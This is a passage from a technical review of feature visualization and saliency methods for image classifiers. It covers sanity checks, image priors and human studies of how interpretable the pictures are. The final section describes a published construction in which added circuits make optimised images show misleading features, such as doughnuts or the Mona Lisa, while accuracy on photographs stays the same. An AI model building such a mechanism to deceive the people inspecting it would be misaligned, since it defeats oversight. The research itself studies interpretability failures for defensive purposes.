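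Trained weights are not random, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argued that trained convolutional filters let only some patches through, which makes the recovery partial. They also argued that the units in the first fully connected layer all have nearly the same gradient, which they inferred from two units whose incoming weights had similar histograms. This inference is weak, because two lists of weights can have the same histogram but have their large values in different places.

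Their measurements are better evidence. For each of 10,000 photographs, they projected two randomly chosen category scores back to the image and measured the distance between the two resulting pictures. In both the trained and the random VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi had thought that gradient maps, too, hardly changed from unit to unit. The two findings may be compatible, since a speckled map can keep its overall shape while its individual pixels change.

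Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient changed greatly, but the other two pictures stayed almost the same. If those two pictures had shown the reasons for the network's answer, they should have changed with it.

Training did affect how much of the background guided backpropagation removed. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the rest random, more of the background disappeared with each additional group of trained convolutional layers. Loading the trained fully connected layers made no visible difference. They also randomised single layers of the fully trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture, randomising a middle layer left much of the background in place, and randomising a layer near the top of the convolutional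 stack had little effect.

### Randomising weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the comparison with a random network into a general test. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when somebody destroys what the network has learned. They destroyed it in three ways:

- They replaced the weights with random ones from the top layer downwards, adding a layer or block at each stage until nothing learned remained.
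- They randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.
- They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to more than 95% accuracy on them, so that it had to memorise labels unrelated to the images.

The networks were Inception v3, trained on ImageNet and randomised in 17 blocks, and two smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity to compare each map with the original. Two were rank correlations, one with the signs of the values and one without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. When they compared gradient maps with random noise, all four measures averaged close to zero, so high values were meaningful.

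The gradient changed substantially under both kinds of randomisation. Guided backpropagation, according to the paper, showed no change however much of the network was random. For a hand X-ray, it produced virtually the same picture from a network trained to estimate a child's age as from one with random weights. Guided backpropagation's maps did change after training on shuffled labels, but they still marked most of each digit and would have looked plausible to an unsuspecting viewer.

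Some methods that multiply the gradient by the image kept producing maps that looked like the photograph as layers were randomised. But the signs in the maps changed, and the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge such maps. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced images very similar to those of guided backpropagation.

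In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested the deconvnet, which the 2018 study had not, along with guided backpropagation and several related methods. They used 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They also confirmed a bug in the 2018 code that had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical even when the early layers were random. With the bug removed, the maps depend on the early layers but not the later ones, as Nie and colleagues had found, so the claim that nothing in the network affects them was too strong.

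The corrected result is still damaging, because the later layers determine the network's output. When Sixt and colleagues randomised those layers or projected a random category instead of the correct one, SSIM stayed close to 1 for most of the modified methods, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods that changed with the category.

Sixt and colleagues then replaced the signal at the top with pairs of random signals and followed each pair down through the layers. With the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and most of the other modified rules, the two signals became more alike at each layer, until the cosine of the angle between them reached at least 0.99. They proved that this must happen for rules that use only positive contributions. They had no such proof for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, and relied instead on the measurements and on Nie and colleagues' analysis.

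### Objections to the randomisation test

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 paper, found that the results of randomisation tests depend on how one draws the new weights, although methods that leave the gradient unmodified were again sensitive to randomisation.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, review further objections. The score can depend on how the maps are processed before comparison, on the network's task, and on noise, which averaging over samples can reduce. Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers' activations in place. Large activations still make large contributions after the weights above them change, so a map may stay similar even if the method is not faulty. They also found that the test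 ranks methods differently from tests that cover the marked pixels and measure the effect on the output.

These objections weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but they do less to defend the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, because the experiments with different units, different categories and the altered panda all used trained weights and supported the same conclusion.

Zheng and colleagues accept the insensitivity but interpret it differently. They show that guided backpropagation and several related rules drop terms that would pull the signal away from the layer's input, so the signal lines up with the input at each step. They extend Nie and colleagues' theorem to any random filters that favour no direction. In their view, the map shows the input information that the network uses for its decision, not a score of each pixel's importance. This would explain why covering the marked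 pixels often changes the network's answer.

The word "uses" is hard to justify. By Zheng and colleagues' own theorem, a random network also returns the photograph, though it has not learned to recognise a cat from the outlines. The map shows information that passed through the active units. Testing whether the decision depended on that information requires a separate experiment, and Zheng and colleagues run one kind of test by feeding the maps back into the network.

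Recent measurements confirm that a layer can preserve much of its input whether or not it has learned anything. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) fitted a linear decoder to each convolutional layer of nine ImageNet networks to reconstruct the patches that the layer receives. In AlexNet, VGG-16 and five others, the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered fell from nearly all in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last. The best predictor of this share was how much the layer has to compress its input. The difference between trained and random weights varied across architectures. The decoder uses the actual activations and undoes only one layer, so it does not test the deconvnet, but the results show why recovering an image is weak evidence of learning.

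By 2026, researchers were still using the randomisation test, but with less confidence in what a pass means. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless for a practical task. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports it only as a complementary diagnostic, citing the problems with randomising from the top. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses it to check whether a new method's maps are just edge detection. They were not, since after the network was completely randomised, the regions selected in 100 photographs overlapped with the original ones by only 4% on average. Deconvnet pictures of upper layers have not passed a comparable check.

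### What a sharp projection is evidence of

A sharp projection is good evidence that the photograph contains the edges it shows and that the early layers responded to them, but much weaker evidence about the unit it was projected from. In the first layer the projection is the unit's own filter, so it is completely reliable there, but in deeper layers it depends less and less on which unit was chosen.

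This changes how to interpret Zeiler and Fergus's nine pictures for each channel. The pictures came from the photographs that excited the channel most, so the choice of photographs already contained information about the channel. If all nine projections show dogs' faces, that is probably because all nine photographs do. The projection adds information only where it leaves out part of the photograph, as with the channel whose pictures showed grass but not the animals. Even there, the early and middle layers may have removed the animals regardless of the channel.

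Projecting a different channel from the same position in the same photograph, with the same switches, would settle the matter. If the animals appear in the new picture and the grass disappears, the channel determines what the picture shows. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a control of this kind, and in the layers they tested the pictures hardly changed.

They exempted activation maximisation from their criticism. Its search can start from noise, so no photograph supplies the outlines, and it recalculates the masks and switches at every step as the image changes.

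## Reconstructing and synthesising images with the help of image priors, since 2011

On large networks, activation maximisation produces noise unless an image prior keeps the result close to natural images. The prior can be a penalty on unnatural pixel patterns or a generator that produces only natural-looking images. Representation inversion also needs a prior, because it searches for an image whose activations in a whole layer match those of a given photograph, and usually many images do. The prior determines which of these is chosen, so some of the detail in the final image comes from the prior.

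### From hand-made descriptors to whole layers

Before 2012, recognition programs mostly relied on hand-designed descriptors such as SIFT and HOG. HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, records how strong the edges in each direction are within small cells of an image. *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez, 2011) rebuilt photographs from SIFT descriptors by finding patches with similar descriptors in a collection of other images and stitching them together. The collection served as the prior because it supplied texture that the descriptors had not recorded. *HOGgles* (Vondrick and colleagues, 2013) trained a program to turn HOG descriptors into pictures. Both papers found that the descriptors retain a great deal of the image.

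Other researchers had shown that, with carefully chosen noise, almost any two images can be given nearly the same SIFT descriptors. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, explained that the two findings are compatible because such noise hardly ever occurs in natural images. Their own method therefore combines a search like Williams's network inversion of 1986 with a prior against noise. Let Φ(x) be the layer's activations for an image x, and Φ₀ the activations to match. Apart from a scaling of the image, the search minimises

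‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖²/‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ |xᵢⱼ|⁶ + λ₂ Σ [(xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢⱼ)²]^(β/2).

The sixth powers keep pixels within a normal range, because doubling a value multiplies its penalty by 64. The last term is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. With β = 1, a rise in brightness from 0 to 1 along a row has a penalty of 1, whether it happens at once or in ten equal steps. With β = 2, the sudden rise still has a penalty of 1, but the gradual one has a penalty of only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that β = 1 left bright spikes at the positions that pooling samples, so they used β = 2, which removed the spikes but softened real edges.

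Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their HOG descriptors. The descriptors of the reconstructions differed from the originals by 28% of the average distance between two photographs' descriptors, compared with 66% for HOGgles. Their method took 60 seconds per image, while HOGgles took two or three. The error fell to 11% when they assigned each edge to its two nearest directions instead of one, so the coarser assignment had made HOG harder to invert.

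These errors measure the difference between descriptors. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, compared the pixels instead and found almost no difference between the two methods, with errors of 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's and 0.61 for HOGgles. On this scale, 1 is the average distance between two photographs, and always giving the average photograph as the reconstruction would produce an error of roughly 0.7. A reconstruction can therefore match the descriptors well even when most of its pixels are wrong.

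### One solution or the average of all

Dosovitskiy and Brox reached a pixel error of 0.24 for HOG with a second network, a decoder, which they trained to turn descriptors or activations back into images. Training minimised the average of ‖x − f(Φ(x))‖² over ImageNet photographs, where f is the decoder. Since the mean of a set of images has the smallest average squared distance to its members, the ideal decoder returns

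f(Φ₀) = E[x | Φ(x) = Φ₀],

the average of all natural images with those activations, each weighted by how common it is. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search instead returns a single image, which depends on the random start.

Suppose a layer consists only of the two-pixel edge detector |x₁ − x₂|, and its activation is 2. If (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are the only natural images with that activation and are equally common, the decoder returns their average, (0, 0), a blank picture for which the detector would give 0. The search returns one of the two edges, which has the right activation but may have the wrong polarity. The decoder's blur indicates what the layer leaves undetermined. To see the same ambiguity with the search, one has to run it several times and compare the results.

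Both teams inverted copies of AlexNet layer by layer. The table lists Mahendran and Vedaldi's errors, again as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two photographs. FC6, FC7 and FC8 are the three fully connected layers at the top.

| Layer | Error in activations | Single image from the search | Average image from the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | almost the original photograph | very similar to the photograph |
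| Convolution 3 | 14.4% | faithful but fuzzier | fine details start to disappear |
| Convolution 5 | 25.7% | still recognisably the same photograph | more detail lost |
| FC6 | 18.6% | similar parts, rearranged | pixel error about twice that of convolution 5 |
| FC7, rectified | 15.5% | several copies of an object at different places and sizes | blurred, with colours and rough positions |
| FC8 | 8.5% | a few recognisable elements | blurred, with colours and rough positions |

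An image only has to match 1,000 numbers at FC8, and many quite different images can do so, so the low error there does not mean that FC8 preserves the photograph best. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the total-variation penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell further, to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

They also reconstructed photographs from the two groups of channels that Krizhevsky had placed on separate processors, using one group at a time. One group preserved coarse colour and the other preserved fine differences in brightness, although nobody had designed them to.

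From the top layers, the decoder recovered colour and position, which the search had lost. But a decoder can guess colours. Dosovitskiy and Brox's often coloured sky, grass and trees correctly from HOG descriptors computed on grey images. To test whether AlexNet itself retains colour, they took a photograph of a red apple, changed its hue to green and to blue, and reconstructed all three versions from FC8. The decoder recovered the colours accurately. Since the apple's shape was the same each time, the difference in colour must have come from the activations.

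Most of this information lay outside the five largest FC8 activations. Setting those five to zero hardly changed the reconstruction, whereas keeping only those five lost most of it. This probably explains the disagreement, because a search that minimises squared distance can get the large activations right and stop with small errors in the others, which together encode the colour. In FC6, the reconstruction depended mainly on which units were active, and replacing every positive activation with the same value hardly affected it.

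Dosovitskiy and Brox also let AlexNet's weights change during training, so that the whole system learned to reproduce images. It could then reconstruct images almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. The original layer therefore lacked detail because AlexNet had learned to classify, not because the layer was too small to hold that detail.

Averaging blurs images, so later decoders produced a plausible image instead. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), Dosovitskiy and Brox added a second network that learned to distinguish reconstructions from photographs, and trained the decoder to produce images that this network would classify as photographs. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) used a model that assigns a probability to each possible image, so several images can be sampled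 for the same activations. A sharp image looks more convincing than a blurred average, but its fine detail may be only one of many possibilities, while the blur shows where the layer leaves the image uncertain.

### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Making an image for a single unit leaves even more undetermined, because there is only one number to satisfy. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied activation maximisation to a large ImageNet classifier in 2013. For each category c, they started from a blank image and maximised

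S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²,

where S_c is the category's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. Several aspects of the category, such as parts seen from different sides, appeared together in one picture. Simonyan and colleagues avoided maximising the probability because it can also rise when other categories' scores fall. With two categories scoring 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73. Lowering the other score to −1 raises this to 0.95 without making the image any more typical of the first category.

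The norm penalty limits contrast but allows any pattern, and in large networks optimisation usually produces fine-grained noise. One reason is that small changes to many inputs add up. If each of AlexNet's 154,587 input values had a weight of only 0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by one brightness level in the right direction would raise a linear response by 1,546, while a person would see faint noise at most.

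That explains why such patterns are strong but not why they are so fine-grained. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attributed much of this to strides and pooling. Because of the stride in AlexNet's first layer, some pixels lie under nine filter positions and others under only four. The gradient therefore varies across the image in a regular grid, and each further stride or pooling step adds its own grid.

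Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested another cause, which could be true alongside the first. The five first-layer edge filters with the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 on natural images, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. For both kinds to influence a second-layer unit equally, its weights for the fine filters must be about 17 times as large as those for the coarse ones. Back-propagation multiplies by these same weights, so it changes the fine patterns far more than the coarse ones.

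### Blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues regularised the image itself after each gradient step. They reduced all pixel values slightly, blurred the image every few steps, and set unimportant pixels to zero. A pixel counted as unimportant if its value was small, or if multiplying its value by its gradient suggested that removing it would barely change the activation. If no pixels are set to zero, every pixel drifts towards some pattern that slightly raises the activation, and these patterns fill the background.

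They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles.

| Shrinkage per step | Blur | Pixels set to zero | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | half, by small value | a few important regions |
| 30% | none | a fifth, by small value | fine detail |
| 0.01% | width 1, every 4 steps | none | coarse shapes |
| none | width 0.5, every 4 steps | nine tenths, by small contribution | only the most influential pixels |

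All four styles came from the same network, so their differences come from the settings, and the features they share are better evidence about the unit. The optimised images also showed more than the photographs that excited a unit most. For a channel that seemed to detect dog faces, they partly revealed a response to flowers. Some pictures of beetles had coherent structure spanning more than 100 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues took this as evidence that a classifier learns an object's overall form as well as a few telltale textures, since a small blur cannot arrange distant parts.

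### A generator as the prior

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced hand-made penalties with one of the sharp decoders from 2016. The decoder G draws an image from a code y, which is a list of FC6 activations. The search changes the code instead of the pixels:

ŷ = arg max h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, and the picture is G(ŷ),

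where h is the activation of the unit under study. The gradient passes from the unit to the pixels and on through the generator to the code. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each value of the code between zero and three standard deviations above its usual activation. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, perhaps because each value controls only a small area. FC6 codes gave whole objects that looked almost real.

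Nguyen and colleagues tested whether these objects came from the units or from the generator by training three new networks, each on the 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered copies. To make the copies, they shuffled the quarters of each photograph for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the photographs for the third. With the same generator, units for the altered categories produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, respectively, while units for the ordinary categories often produced coherent, naturally coloured and sharp objects. The generator therefore did not simply impose whole objects and natural colours on every unit.

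Nguyen and colleagues also examined categories whose synthesised pictures lacked a clear object, showing, for example, patches of fur instead of a standing dog. For five such categories, they moved the photographs with a standard view of the object into new categories and retrained the network. The units for the new categories then produced whole school buses and standing terriers. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps, which had given clear pictures from the start.

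These tests support the broad features of the pictures more than the details. Nguyen and colleagues argued that if a picture for "lawn mower" contains grass, one can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But the generator learned from the same ImageNet photographs, in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it may add grass even if the unit does not respond to grass. One could test this by training a unit on lawn mowers with random backgrounds and checking whether grass still appears.

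The generator can also cause a poor picture. The one Nguyen and colleagues used had been trained to invert CaffeNet, and picture quality declined when they visualised networks whose design differed more from CaffeNet's. Faces came out badly even for CaffeNet. They chose their settings for image quality and found no correlation between how strongly a picture excited a unit and how recognisable the picture was. A viewer therefore cannot judge from a picture's realism how strongly it excites the unit.

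### Waves and random transformations

Olah and colleagues obtained clear pictures from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) without a learned generator. They used the Fourier transform to describe the image as a sum of waves, and scaled each wave according to its usual strength in photographs. If z is the number that the search adjusts for a wave and w is the wave's scale, the wave's strength in the image is wz. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is w times the gradient with respect to the wave's strength. Converting the resulting change in z back into a change in strength multiplies it by w again. In plain gradient ascent, a broad wave with w = 10 therefore changes 100 times as fast as a fine wave with w = 1, if the gradients with respect to their strengths are equal. Olah and colleagues treated colours similarly, using combinations that are uncorrelated in photographs.

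Changing the coordinates leaves the best image the same but alters the path of the search, and so which of many local peaks it reaches. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the change only sped up the search or also acted as a prior. The search had still not converged after many steps, but the new coordinates did seem to reduce noise with all other remedies switched off.

Before each step, they also shifted the image at random by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5° and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. Only patterns that survive these changes can keep growing. For example, averaging an image with a copy shifted by one pixel completely cancels stripes that alternate every pixel, while stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 98% of their contrast.

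To show more than one optimum, Olah and colleagues optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. For one channel, a single optimised image contained eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. The varied images included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the channel mostly responds to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. However, the reward can introduce unrelated details to make the images differ.

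### Fixing the strength of every wave

These remedies worked less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied Olah and colleagues' method to a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. On average across all 1,000 categories, the resulting pictures had far more energy at high spatial frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

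Their method, MACO, removes the excess by fixing every wave's strength, or magnitude, at its average over ImageNet photographs. It adjusts only the phases, which people mainly rely on to recognise objects. This constrains the image much more tightly than the fixed norm in Erhan and colleagues' search. MACO needs only two random changes, added noise and cropping.

Fel and colleagues tested the resulting pictures on six other classifiers. These classified pictures made from a ResNet as the intended category in 82–97% of cases, compared with 20–64% for pictures made with Olah and colleagues' method. This suggests that the pictures contain features that many networks use. But natural magnitudes probably make any image easier to classify, and a picture that correctly showed a peculiarity of one network would score badly on this test.

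Removing parts of the method shows how much activation is lost by making the pictures look natural. In the table, the score is the average activation for the category. The distance compares the pictures with photographs of the same category, and a lower distance means they are more similar.

| Method, on the FlexiViT transformer | Category score | Distance from photographs |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, without its optional transparency mask | 5.05 | 208 |
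| Also without random crops | 8.18 | 299 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 325 |
| Olah and colleagues' method | 3.22 | 259 |
| The same without random transformations | 12.4 | 313 |

The images that produced the strongest responses in the units looked the least like photographs. MACO did better than Olah and colleagues' full method on both measures, so strong responses and natural images do not always conflict. Within each method, though, more natural images produced weaker responses. Fel and colleagues warned that showing a misleading feature a network relies on may require an image with unnatural magnitudes.

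### What each prior adds

For a linear unit with filter w, we can calculate the prior's effect exactly. With a norm penalty, the best image is w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the filter, and a fixed norm also gives a scaled copy. The other priors give different images.

| Prior | Best image for a linear unit | What comes from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty | the filter | contrast |
| Total variation with β = 2 | the filter with its finer waves weakened, about fourfold for each doubling of frequency | softness |
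| Random shifts, with a norm penalty | the filter averaged over those shifts | blur |
| Fixed magnitudes | waves with the filter's phases and the photographs' magnitudes | the strength of every wave |
| Learned generator | the image closest in pattern to the filter among those the generator can draw at similar contrast | everything the filter leaves open |

Even for the simplest unit, only the norm penalty recovers the filter, and that prior fails on large networks. MACO could not show a unit's preference for plain stripes as stripes alone, because the image must also contain all other waves at their usual strengths. When random rotations are used, the resulting image is poor evidence of how precisely a unit is tuned to orientation.

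Olah and colleagues arranged the methods on a scale from no prior to real photographs. Using no prior yields noise, while photographs can mislead because they contain many things that merely accompany what excites the unit. A learned generator is close to photographs on this scale and shares some of this weakness. The stronger the prior, the less certain it is that any particular detail comes from the unit rather than from the prior. Researchers can partly compensate by changing the prior and keeping only the details that reappear, as with Yosinski and colleagues' four styles.

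### Diffusion models and embeddings, 2025–2026

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still visualises units and channels by gradient ascent on an image, but much recent work takes its prior from diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) keeps one such model, Stable Diffusion, unchanged and searches for a text prompt whose images activate chosen units in a classifier. These can be intermediate or output units.

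Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, objected that a prompt can lead only to images that the model draws from words, while many internal features have no good verbal description. They proposed to change the distribution of natural images directly. Let p(x) be the probability of a natural image and s(x) the activation of the feature. Among all distributions with a required average activation, the one closest to p is

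q(x) = p(x) e^(βs(x))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. "Closest" here means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one distribution differs from another. At β = 0, this gives ordinary images. At β = 2, if two images are equally natural and one excites the feature by 1 more, that image is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

In the same formula, if e^(−λR(x)) takes the place of p(x), maximising s(x) − λR(x) finds the single most probable image, so each penalty amounts to a rough guess about natural images. The most probable image can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nearly every actual sequence has about 600 heads. Zhou and colleagues therefore draw samples with a diffusion model. At each step, their method estimates the finished image and adjusts the current one slightly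 in the direction that would raise the feature's activation.

They tested it on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels. The features were weighted combinations of a layer's channels, found by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. For 100 features, they tuned each method to reach a similar activation and scored the pictures with two automatic measures of image quality.

| Method | Average activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
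|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.423 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer, which adjusts a prompt | 15.34 | 0.326 | 6.75 |
| Zhou and colleagues' sampling | 16.20 | 0.579 | 6.78 |

The result shows that natural-looking images can excite these features about as much as MACO's stranger ones at the level chosen. It is weaker evidence of which picture describes the feature better, because a diffusion model will do well on measures of image quality. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues guided the sampling with both a feature and a text description and increased the weight of the text. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 across four pictures while their content changed greatly, so a strong response did not show that the feature had determined what the picture contained. They acknowledged that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that are important to how the model works.

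Diffusion models have also become a subject of study themselves. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches for an image that excites a feature inside a diffusion model at a chosen step of the noise removal, adjusting the model's compressed version of the image rather than its pixels. The search starts from an image the model generated with the feature artificially strengthened. The starting point therefore already contains some of the feature's effects, so the final image is not fully independent evidence of what excites the feature.

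Researchers also apply gradient-based inversion to CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a shared space. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) found that paintings by people and by AI separate along the two directions in which their embeddings vary most. To see what the main direction represents, Asperti started from AI-generated paintings and searched for a small change δ to the pixels that would move the embedding along it. The search limited the size of δ and penalised its total variation, so the prior applied to the change and not to the whole image.

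For one painting, the coordinate along the main direction rose from 0.03 to 0.43, although no pixel value changed by more than 4.4% of its full range. The finished image still looked like a natural painting, as a prior is supposed to ensure, but viewers could hardly see the difference and so had almost no visible clue to what the direction represents.

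## Whether the pictures explain the units, and whether units are the right thing to picture

If a picture explains what a channel responds to, a person who has seen it should be able to predict how the channel will respond to a new photograph. From 2020, researchers tested this on volunteers and crowdworkers, and optimised images did worse than many people expected. An older doubt is whether channels are the right thing to picture. A network may represent its features as directions, which are weighted combinations of a layer's channels. If so, a picture of one channel would show a mixture of features.

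### Predicting a channel's response

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on the middle layers of a network. In each trial, people saw nine images that strongly excited one channel of InceptionV1 and nine that excited it least. These examples were either photographs or synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method. People then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that excited it. Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second.

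In the first experiment, people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic examples and in 92% with photographs. Guessing would give 50%, and people who saw no examples did little better. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. The gap was wider in the second experiment, with 72% correct for synthetic examples and 91% for photographs. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference, nor did choosing channels that looked especially easy to interpret.

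People therefore learn something about a channel from synthetic images, but they learn more from photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. The task favours photographs in one respect, because the images to be judged are also photographs and a person can match them by their general look. Borowski and colleagues answered that the test should use natural images because the aim is to explain how a network responds to them.

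Synthetic images are supposed to separate features that occur together in photographs. Dogs' eyes nearly always come with dogs' faces, so nine photographs cannot show which of the two excites a channel. An optimised image should contain only what excites the channel. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, with 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a channel, and in each copy they covered a different square of 90×90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels it hid. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more.

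Crowdworkers were right 67% of the time with synthetic examples, and 66% or 67% of the time with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. They scored 60% without any examples, guessing from the photograph alone, and would have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. The examples thus added about seven percentage points, and synthetic images were no better than the others at helping people identify the cause. The two researchers, who had designed the task, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers. The size of the square limits what the experiment could reveal, since a large square can cover an eye and most of a face together.

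### Larger and newer networks

Better networks might have clearer channels, either because they classify more as people do or because they have room to give each feature its own channel. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task on nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers judged 767 units, which in the convolutional networks were mostly whole channels.

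With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were slightly harder. Synthetic images did worse than photographs on every network for which the researchers made them. They made none for transformers because they found no convincing method. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial changes to its input gave more helpful synthetic images than the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful for the same units.

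These scores come from an easy version of the task, in which the two photographs to be judged lie at the extreme ends of a unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested photographs from the 99th and 1st percentiles. Accuracy fell sharply when the unit was explained with photographs, and almost to chance when it was explained with synthetic images. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the new photographs belonged to a separate group with its own kind of response. Berkes and Wiskott had warned that an optimal stimulus may reveal little about what usually drives a unit, and here the problem affects even fairly strong responses.

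The scores also overstate what people learn from the examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which show almost nothing about it. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, presumably because they could still reject whichever photograph resembled the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its baseline (about 26 points, against 23 for ResNet-50), so small differences between networks on this task mean little.

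Elimination may also explain part of the photographs' advantage over synthetic images, since it is easier to recognise a photograph as similar to other photographs. But it probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, which remained when Borowski and colleagues showed people a single strongly activating example and no weakly activating ones. In that condition, people scored about 73% with a photograph and 65% with a synthetic image.

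### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether an optimised image could be completely wrong about a unit. They built a small circuit that makes it so. Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The circuit adds a classifier E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image or noise. Three more units combine these:

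B = max(0, D − kE), C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)), A = B + C,

where k is a large number, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, B is zero and C is 8, so A responds just as F does. Activation maximisation starts from noise, where E = 0. Now C is zero and A equals D, so the gradient leads towards a doughnut. Anyone who optimised an image for A would conclude that it detects doughnuts, although on photographs it responds only to feathers.

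With such a circuit on every output of InceptionV1, the researchers could shuffle the pictures among the categories or make them all show the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the circuit's classifier occasionally made a mistake. In a ResNet-50, they instead added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the highest value seen on photographs, since synthetic images usually excite a channel much more strongly than any photograph does. All 512 channels in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

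Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a circuit like this, but it might produce a milder version, in which synthetic images and photographs excite the same output by different routes. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in an unaltered InceptionV1. For each category, they optimised an image for the output and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs from that category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs from the same category would score 1 and two from different categories would score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored close to 0. The activations for an image optimised for a cat category were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

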